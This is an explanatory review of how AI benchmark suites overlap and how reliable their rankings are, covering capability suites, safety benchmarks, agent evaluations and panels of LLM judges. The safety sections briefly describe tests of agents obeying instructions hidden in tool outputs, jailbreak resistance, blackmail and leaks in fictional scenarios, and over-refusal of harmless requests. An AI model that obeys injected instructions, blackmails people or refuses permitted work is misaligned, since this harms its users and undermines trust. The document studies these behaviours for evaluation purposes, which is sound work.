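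In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) compared results for all the models in each table with results for the half that had the highest average scores. The twelve-benchmark set below combines the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. LiveBench is a separate suite. The largest set, from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes tests of agents and image understanding.

| Suite | Scores per model | Models | Effective dimensionality, all models | Strongest half |
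|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 458 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Both versions combined | 12 | 295 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI set | 31 | 49 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

In the first three rows, the benchmarks overlap much less among strong models. Selecting the top half can produce most of this pattern by itself, so the pattern doesn't establish that strong models differ in more kinds of ability. If twelve benchmarks share only one factor and all correlate 0.65, their effective dimensionality is 2.1, the same as in the second row. If scores are normally distributed, keeping only the models with above-average mean scores lowers the correlations to 0.38 and raises the effective dimensionality to 4.6. This happens because the general factor varies less among the remaining models, so the parts specific to each benchmark, including noise, make up more of the differences.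 For the six-benchmark suite, the same calculation predicts 3.5, which is more than Wang measured.

The effective dimensionality of 4.7 measured for the strongest half of models on LiveBench is also hardly distinguishable from what random data would give. That half contains just 19 models, and Sha and Zhao's formula for random data gives about 5.1 for seven unrelated columns and 19 models.

The Epoch AI set shows the opposite pattern, perhaps partly because chance correlations are larger when the table shrinks to about 25 models. Its 49 models were already a selection of leading models. Its higher figure suggests that varied benchmarks capture more differences between models, although its 31 benchmarks still behave like far fewer independent ones.

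Wang also derives geometric bounds on what a suite leaves unmeasured, by treating each benchmark as a measurement of the width of a convex shape. On this theory, the unresolved difference between two models with matching scores could be 26 to 385 times the score gap between the top two models, depending on the suite. Wang is a single independent author, and these bounds should count as conjectures until others have checked the proofs and their assumptions. Anyone with the score tables can recompute the effective dimensionalities, which don't depend on the bounds.

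Some correlations between benchmarks change sign depending on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5, but in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64. They attribute the reversal largely to model size. When they control for size, however, the correlation falls only to +0.32 in the full table and barely changes in the subset, at −0.63, so size seems to be only part of the explanation. Differences in training or in how the subset was selected may account for the rest. An evaluator who dropped MuSR because of the full-table correlation could lose useful information when choosing among well-known models.

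Studies of models that process images as well as text also find that the overlap between tests depends on which models are compared. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, used results for more than a hundred such models. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, most pairs of task types correlated above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, and the overlap was clearly lower among the 50 strongest. Across 18 benchmarks, a random half of the items was typically enough to reproduce the full ranking of models almost exactly, but predicting their scores well took more than 90% of the items.

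Zhang and colleagues also used 37 models to compare four benchmarks of mathematics with images, and found only moderate agreement. MathVista correlated least with the others, partly because 30–40% of its questions, including general questions about pictures, were not traditional mathematics. When the researchers removed general questions of this kind, its correlation with the other three rose. The usual screening rule, which favours benchmarks with low correlations, would have rated MathVista the most valuable addition of the four.

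### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

The idea of one dominant factor predates this work. As Kearns recounts, Burnell and colleagues fitted a factor model to 29 language models in 2023 and found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, with generally positive correlations between tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a list of 3,862 and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance among the remaining 591. The same year, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance in seven benchmarks across 77 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks and again supports a single factor, which explains 75% of the variance.

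Researchers disagree about what this factor is. Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH subtasks, using a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a method based on principal components.

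Size is only part of the explanation, however. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Ruan and colleagues found that their components predicted performance on complex tasks better than parameter count or training computation did, so the components probably capture more than those quantities. Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't show that the factor isn't real, since making a model larger may be what makes it better at many things.

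Progress over time could also produce a general factor, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores on five benchmarks for 19 well-known models and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he subtracted the trend by release date from each benchmark, so that a model counted as strong only if it beat the expectation for its date, the share fell to 77%. Progress over time therefore inflates the factor but doesn't fully explain it.

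Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have specialised, from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 77% among models released from April to September 2024. The evidence is weak because each group contains only seven models and no second factor passed his permutation test.

He also claims that models trade one ability against another once the general factor is removed, but his method would produce a negative average correlation even if no trade-off existed. He found an average correlation of −0.24 between what remained of the five benchmarks. If all five load equally on the first component and have equal variance left over, subtracting that component forces the remainders to sum to zero for every model, so their average correlation must be exactly −0.25, and his loadings were almost equal.

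Shared training could also produce a general factor, because most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and developers tune them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. Krakauer compares this to a dispute in psychology. Spearman took the positive correlations between mental tests as a sign of one underlying ability, but Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they also arise if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small, separate processes. Both explanations can fit the same correlation matrix, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which is correct.

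Experiments that change one part of training while holding size and data fixed could separate these explanations. If benchmarks correlate because developers follow similar recipes, the correlations should weaken as the recipes diverge, and earlier measurements of overlap would become outdated. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025 and never included closed ones, so the 1.7 dimensions found in its data may not describe the models that companies are releasing now.

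## Do safety benchmarks overlap, and do they measure safety?

Safety benchmarks overlap less than capability benchmarks. Two tests of bias may rank the same models quite differently, while some safety tests rank models much as a reasoning test would. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A developer can use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. Several studies from 2026 have examined how far this correlation holds and how well safety benchmarks agree with one another. Like the studies of capability suites, they mostly compare scores with other scores, not with expert ratings of the models.

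### Convergent and discriminant validity

In psychology, a test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different concepts. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two checks in 1959 in a design where researchers measure every concept by every method. For AI models, researchers could test both refusal and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, then test both again with free text graded by an LLM judge. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly than the two refusal tests, the scores depend more on the method than on the concept.

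Published benchmarks don't fill such a grid, and few if any have been checked well enough to serve as a standard for the rest, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks. They labelled each of their 56 benchmarks with one concept, based on what its developers say it measures. Seventeen fell under four capability concepts: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 fell under seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format, which left 48 for the analysis.

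### Benchmarks with the same label

Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated with each other, but, leaving out summarisation, those with different labels correlated just as strongly on average. A reasoning benchmark could replace a knowledge benchmark with little effect on the ranking.

The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

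Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks item by item. For each pair, they fitted two item response models, one that gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gives it a separate ability for each. They then tested how well each version predicted held-out answers, using AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label.

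The gap between capability and safety benchmarks in average correlation was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later models, so old, weak models don't explain it.

### The effect of the scoring format

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how they ask questions and grade answers. Desai and colleagues used a partial Mantel test, a regression on pairs of benchmarks, to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two share a concept and whether they share a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a label exactly, and free text graded by an LLM judge. Sharing a format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. Both were statistically significant.

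When the regression distinguished only between LLM judging and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept nearly coincide in the refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks tested. In that set, LLM judges grade only refusal benchmarks, and they grade all of those except the multiple-choice version of SGBench. The regression therefore has little data to separate the effect of format from that of concept. The multiple-choice version of SGBench did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but that is a single case.

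The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because several report separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias as such, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that the scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by an average of 0.72. A developer who adds a race section to an existing gender benchmark may therefore learn little new about how models differ.

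Changing the LLM judge made almost no difference. When Desai and colleagues regraded four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3-30B, none of their nine main results changed by more than 0.06. The format effect is therefore not specific to one judge, although both judges may share some errors.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models on each of their eight safety benchmarks and applied factor analysis to the results. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69%, and three explain 77%. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, so the number of factors is uncertain. For the six capability benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, one factor would explain about 70% of the variance, judging by their average correlation.

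| Factor | Benchmarks | How they are graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | LLM judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching strings of text |

Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that these names only summarise which benchmarks' scores go together. For instance, Do-Not-Answer is a set of requests that a model should refuse, but its scores go with those of a truthfulness test. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, but its scores go with those of a health benchmark instead of those of HarmBench.

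Another possible explanation is that the three factors partly reflect differences in grading, since the benchmarks within each factor are graded in similar ways (last column of the table). Regrading all the answers with a single method would show how much of the three-factor structure remains.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Safety benchmarks conflict most clearly when some reward refusing harmful requests and others reward answering harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, it correlates between −0.67 and −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate 0.89 with each other. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two groups of benchmarks. Their item-level analysis found no other pair of concepts for which separate abilities were more necessary.

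The two benchmarks conflict because an AI model that refuses requests more readily refuses more harmless ones as well as more harmful ones. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and answers 84% of harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it refuses 93% of harmful requests but answers only 69% of harmless ones. If AI models differed only in their thresholds, the two benchmarks would rank them in opposite orders.

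Models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the averages are 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the threshold is 1.5, the model gets 93% right on both benchmarks. Differences in this ability raise the correlation between the two benchmarks. The negative correlations suggest that differences in threshold currently have the larger effect, though perhaps less so than before, since Desai and colleagues found −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones.

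Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict the three-factor study. They tested 61 configurations of models from five families on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. In a factor analysis of the answers, the first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, above the ratio of 3 they had set as the threshold for treating the data as one-dimensional. Models that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others.

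Both findings can be true because MultiJail covers only part of what the eight benchmarks cover. All its prompts are harmful, and one LLM judge grades every answer by how safely the model refused. It resembles a suite of only HarmBench-like tests, with no harmless requests or factual questions that could reveal a second dimension. Even among harmful prompts, the result may depend on the prompt set, since the ratio was only 3.3 on XSafety, another multilingual set.

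Both studies suggest that if a suite already tests refusal, adding another set of harmful requests will mostly repeat the existing ranking of models, even if the requests cover a new type of harm. The new set could still expose a serious weakness in a particular model.

### Disagreement between agent benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one safety benchmark for agents could replace another when a developer is choosing a model. They used the official code of four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models:

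- R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it.

A different model came first on each:

| Model | R-Judge: safe records labelled correctly | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety |
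|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst score on R-Judge's safe records, because it labelled nearly every record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may also overstate its safety, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

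R-Judge's headline metric, F1, could mislead anyone who adds the benchmark to a suite, because a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore models that make real distinctions. F1 combines precision $p$ (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall $c$ (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) as $2pc/(p+c)$. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so the program has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

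The study also shows that a small sample of models can easily produce a false pattern. Among the first seven models, success rate on R-Judge's safe records correlated −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with all 18, leaving out one developer's models could shift the correlation to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore a poor reason to add a benchmark to a suite or drop one.

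Some agent tests did agree with other tests. Safety on AgentHarm correlated 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate set of harmful prompts, after Wang and colleagues removed the part of each score that general knowledge could predict. The estimate comes from 19 models, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm with tools and the other in plain text, so the result suggests that tests of a narrowly defined behaviour can agree across quite different settings.

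### Which safety scores follow capability?

Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than it follows other bias benchmarks, which is an example of the problem described in *Safetywashing*. The factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had already grouped BBQ with reasoning tests in 2023, so Desai and colleagues were checking a specific prediction. The finding matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported at the release of some leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could improve such a model's reported bias score just by making it reason better.

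DecodingTrust-Fair has a similar problem. A model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, given attributes such as race, gender, age and education, and it gets a worse score if its predictions differ between groups. Models that do better on knowledge benchmarks tend to score worse on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this correlation is stronger by 0.14 than the one with bias benchmarks. A model that knows more about how incomes differ between groups may reproduce those differences in its predictions.

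The same check can also show that a benchmark measures something distinct from general capability, as it did for OR-Bench. Its correlation with other over-refusal benchmarks was at least 0.52 higher than its correlation with any group of capability benchmarks.

For broader groups of safety benchmarks, the evidence is mixed. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. But the average difference was only 0.04, ignoring the signs of the correlations. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The unsafe behaviour group includes WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so a model that learns more science will tend to look less safe. This link between capability and danger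 is real, and a developer can't use it to present a capability gain as a safety gain. Desai and colleagues also counted refusals on WMDP as wrong answers, so their results don't separate ignorance from refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

For agents, the correlation between safety scores and capability depends on the metric and the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's F1 correlated 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but its success rate on safe records correlated only 0.16. They also combined MMLU with GPQA into a general knowledge score. Models that scored higher did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), and knowledge was nearly unrelated to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). After they added newer models, the correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain both changes. More knowledgeable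 models were not consistently safer or less safe.

### Weak models that look safe

A model can also get a good safety score because it is too weak to do harm. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with jailbreaks written for ten countries and counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals. Among the 27 local models, the rate of these non-answers had a correlation of −0.81 with the attackers' success rate. Some negative correlation is inevitable because unsafe answers, refusals and non-answers add up to 100%. But one this strong suggests that several local models resisted attacks by giving non-answers rather than by refusing.

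Ambiguous answers also cause the unstable rankings of small models in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. The study tests 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters on benchmarks that give 1 point for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. Suppose model A's answers are 60% safe, 10% ambiguous and 30% harmful, and model B's are 35% safe, 55% ambiguous and 10% harmful. Per 100 answers, A leads by 65 points to 62.5. B leads by 90 to 70 if ambiguous answers count as safe, but A leads by 60 to 35 if they count as harmful.

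The study compares two judges for 16 of the models. GPT-4o labelled 55% of HarmBench answers ambiguous. When the researchers varied the credit for ambiguous answers or excluded them, the average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with a Llama judge. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, plainly dangerous requests, GPT-4o labelled only 6% of answers ambiguous, and the average gap was less than one place.

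Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, gave ambiguous answers more often, so the rankings partly reflect how well a model can write a clear answer. Published results for larger models show much less ambiguity, which suggests that this instability mainly affects small ones. Correlations computed from a table with many small models may therefore reflect differences in fluency.

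### What a weak correlation can mean

A benchmark that correlates weakly with the rest of a suite may cover something new, but it may also be noisy or define the concept differently. A weak correlation alone is therefore not evidence that the benchmark will improve the suite.

The observed correlation between two benchmarks equals the correlation they would have without noise, multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two refusal tests would correlate 0.9 without noise and each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.45, and running one test again would help almost as much as adding the other. The observed correlation is also 0.45 for two tests that each have a reliability of 0.9 and would correlate 0.5 without noise, but these tests measure largely different things.

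Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues simulated answers that depended on a single ability. The first component explained only 24% of the variance when each model answered each prompt once, but 73% when the researchers combined ten answers to each prompt. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each agent benchmark, so their data can't show how much of the disagreement would recur in a second run.

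Benchmarks can also define bias in conflicting ways. DecodingTrust-Fair penalises a model for predicting different outcomes for different groups. Another benchmark under the bias label in Desai and colleagues' study measures "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that treats everyone identically will do well on the first and badly on the second. The benchmarks would disagree even if both scores were perfectly reliable, because their developers have different ideas of fairness. Averaging the scores doesn't settle which idea the suite should follow, and experts asked to rate "bias" would first have to agree on what it means.

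A common reply is that safety has many aspects, so its tests need not agree. Desai and colleagues make this point themselves and don't treat weak correlations as a sign of badly made benchmarks. They compare safety concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up points for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. Similarly, leaking personal data and helping with weapons are both harmful, whether or not the same models do both.

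This reply is convincing for tests of different behaviours, but less so for two tests of gender bias that rank models differently, unless their developers can explain which different aspects of gender bias they measure. It also makes the suite builder's task harder, because a safety benchmark that need not agree with the others has to be justified by something outside the table of scores, such as expert ratings of the same models or evidence of harm in actual use. Similarly, the Apgar score includes heart rate because of medical knowledge of newborns, not because of how heart rate correlates with the other signs.

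## Which errors remain however many tasks or automated judges are added?

Adding tasks to a benchmark averages out only the errors that vary from task to task, and adding judges does the same only for errors that vary from judge to judge. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, lets an evaluator estimate how much error adding tasks or judges would remove.

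### Splitting the variation in scores

Suppose an evaluator runs a set of models on the same tasks through the same few scaffolds. Some models do better whatever the task or scaffold, and a ranking should capture this lasting difference. A task that is equally hard for every model lowers all the scores without changing their order. But a model may also be unusually good at particular tasks, or work unusually well with a particular scaffold. Statisticians call such an advantage an interaction, and it can change the ranking when someone repeats the evaluation with other tasks or another scaffold.

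With $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance of the interactions between models and tasks, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of those between models and scaffolds. The last part, $\sigma_e^2$, covers chance and any advantage that a model has only on one task in one scaffold. The formula divides each source of error by the number of conditions that average it out. With unlimited tasks, two of the three error terms vanish and the scaffold term stays:

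$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

In an invented example, let $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ both be 1, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ be 2 and $\sigma_e^2$ be 3.29:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.73 |

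Doubling the number of tasks raises reliability by about 0.01. Halving the number of tasks and using the saved runs for two more scaffolds raises reliability by almost 0.10 without increasing the total number of runs.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

A company that will deploy one model in one scaffold has no reason to average over scaffolds. It wants to rank complete systems, so whatever the scaffold contributes is part of what it is measuring. The reliability of a ranking of systems is

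$$\frac{V}{V + E/n_i}$$

Here $V$, the variance of the lasting differences between systems, is the sum of $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ and the variance between scaffolds, $\sigma_A^2$. The error variance $E$ is the sum of $\sigma_{IM}^2$, $\sigma_e^2$ and the variance of the interactions between scaffolds and tasks, $\sigma_{IA}^2$. All the error now shrinks as tasks are added. If $\sigma_A^2$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_{IA}^2$ is 3 in the example, the ranking of systems on 50 tasks has a reliability of 0.94, but the ranking of models from the same runs has a reliability of only 0.64.

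Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar gap in real leaderboards. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks, nine from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and thirteen from the Harbor Index. Their main estimates come from the Princeton leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The tasks include browsing the web, fixing software and handling airline bookings. Each run either passes or fails, so they estimated the variances on the log-odds scale, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing.

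Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of the ranking ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed model-scaffold combinations, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Reliability here is the squared correlation between observed scores and lasting differences, so the range for models corresponds to correlations of about 0.38 to 0.92.

Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of any of the nine benchmarks' model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks alone could raise reliability above 0.75 on only two of the nine benchmarks: CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and SciCode, a set of research programming problems.

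Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. A developer who tests models on Online-Mind2Web in a single scaffold may therefore credit a model with an advantage that comes from its pairing with that scaffold.

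These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web's scaffold agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The scaffolds also weren't a random sample, since most benchmarks paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. According to the formula, adding tasks can't remove scaffold error, but estimating that error precisely on a particular benchmark would require more scaffolds.

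A well-made benchmark can have low reliability. If the models in a table are nearly equal, $\sigma_M^2$ is small and they are hard to rank even with a careful test. The same benchmark could rank a more varied group well.

### Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues also report a result that favours suites with more benchmarks. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, a typical single benchmark has a projected reliability of about 0.44. Dividing the same number of tasks among all nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75.

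A single benchmark does worse because a model's advantage on it may not carry over to others, and more tasks from the same benchmark repeat that advantage. With $n_b$ benchmarks and a fixed total of $N$ tasks, the error variance is

$$\frac{1}{n_b}\left(\sigma_{BM}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{BMA}^2}{n_a}\right) + \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{IM}^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_a}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}$$

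The first term contains the advantages a model has on one benchmark ($\sigma_{BM}^2$) or on one benchmark in one scaffold ($\sigma_{BMA}^2$). Only this term changes when the evaluator spreads the tasks more widely.

The two published reliabilities allow a rough projection to other numbers of benchmarks. The error variance is 1.27 times $\sigma_M^2$ at a reliability of 0.44 and 0.33 times at 0.75. To produce this drop, the first term must be about 1.06 times $\sigma_M^2$ with one benchmark, which leaves 0.22 times $\sigma_M^2$ for the other two terms together.

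| Benchmarks sharing the same number of tasks | Projected reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 0.82 |

Adding benchmarks therefore has diminishing returns too, although the first few help far more than extra tasks would. To go beyond about 0.82, the evaluator would need more scaffolds or more tasks in total.

Some benchmarks are more informative than others, but the projection treats them all as about equally informative. Dropping CORE-Bench Hard increased the uncertainty of the pooled ranking more than dropping any other benchmark did. A new benchmark also needs to share enough models and scaffolds with the others for the analysis to distinguish a strong model from an easy benchmark. The Harbor Index data showed the same general pattern, but included only three to eight tasks per benchmark.

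Spreading tasks widely can also save money. Running the full Princeton set costs more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that a balanced selection of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, which is 83% less than the full set, with a slightly lower reliability of 0.71.

They checked their estimates of the lasting differences between models against results on four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores. Their estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and chance could explain each difference taken alone.

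All this concerns capability, because the nine benchmarks measure whether agents complete tasks. For safety, the value of testing many kinds of behaviour depends on what the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. An average over tests of privacy, deception and weapons assistance helps an evaluator who wants a model's overall record, but one interested only in deception needs several different tests of deception.

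### When extra questions keep helping

Within one benchmark, the returns to extra questions can fall much more slowly. An informal exercise from July 2026 estimated this decline for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, using about 70 AI models and 1,000 questions. It began by using an item response model to predict each AI model's chance of passing each question. The difference between this chance and the actual result is called a residual. If a single ability explained all the overlap between questions, the residuals on different questions would be uncorrelated. But residuals on questions about the same topic could be correlated, because an AI model that does better than expected on one geometry problem may do so on the next.

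The average correlation between residuals was only about 0.0008. At that correlation, the formula for the effective number makes 100 questions equivalent to about 93 independent ones, 1,000 to about 556 and 2,000 to about 769. The second thousand questions add less than half as much as the first, but that is still equivalent to more than 200 independent questions.

The estimate is unstable. Other ways of calculating it on the full set gave 0.0013 and 0.0019, and at the higher figure 1,000 questions provide only as much information as about 345 independent ones. With a random 200 questions, the uncertainty was nearly as large as the estimate, so someone planning a new benchmark could not learn much from a small pilot. The method also falsely assumes that all questions are equally informative, and the exercise was not peer reviewed. It is best read as an illustration that tiny correlations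 matter when there are hundreds of questions.

These slow returns are compatible with the low ceilings for agents. The Omni-MATH calculation concerns a model's position on the one ability that Omni-MATH measures, in one format. Hardy and colleagues asked whether a ranking would hold under a different scaffold or benchmark. A thousand mathematics questions may measure a model's position on that one ability very precisely while providing almost no evidence about whether the ranking would hold.

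### Panels of LLM judges

Grading adds errors of its own. A common remedy is to have several LLM judges grade each answer and take a majority vote or an average. If the judges made mistakes independently, a large panel would almost always be right. Researchers can check whether mistakes are independent by comparing the judges' verdicts with trusted labels and counting how often two judges are wrong about the same answer.

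Suppose two judges each grade 100 answers and each makes 30 mistakes. Independent judges would both be wrong on about 9 answers. If they are both wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.17 - 0.30 \times 0.30}{0.30 \times 0.70} = 0.38$$

Averaging this correlation over all pairs of judges and applying the effective-number formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information. These correlations are calculated across individual answers, not across models like the earlier ones.

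In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

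In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two answers. The main panel had ten judges, using five small open models with two prompts each. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, from seven model families with three prompts each, to check labels on shopping products. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's score for an answer was close to a reference score, then calculated the correlation between the judges' records.

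| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Acharya and colleagues | 3 | 0.45–0.53 | About 1.5 |

In Kohli's data, the first five judges were worth 1.96, and the last four together added only 0.22. Acharya and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in the error itself, which fell sharply as panels grew from one judge to three but changed little with a fourth. They tested no panels larger than four, so their data can't rule out small gains beyond that.

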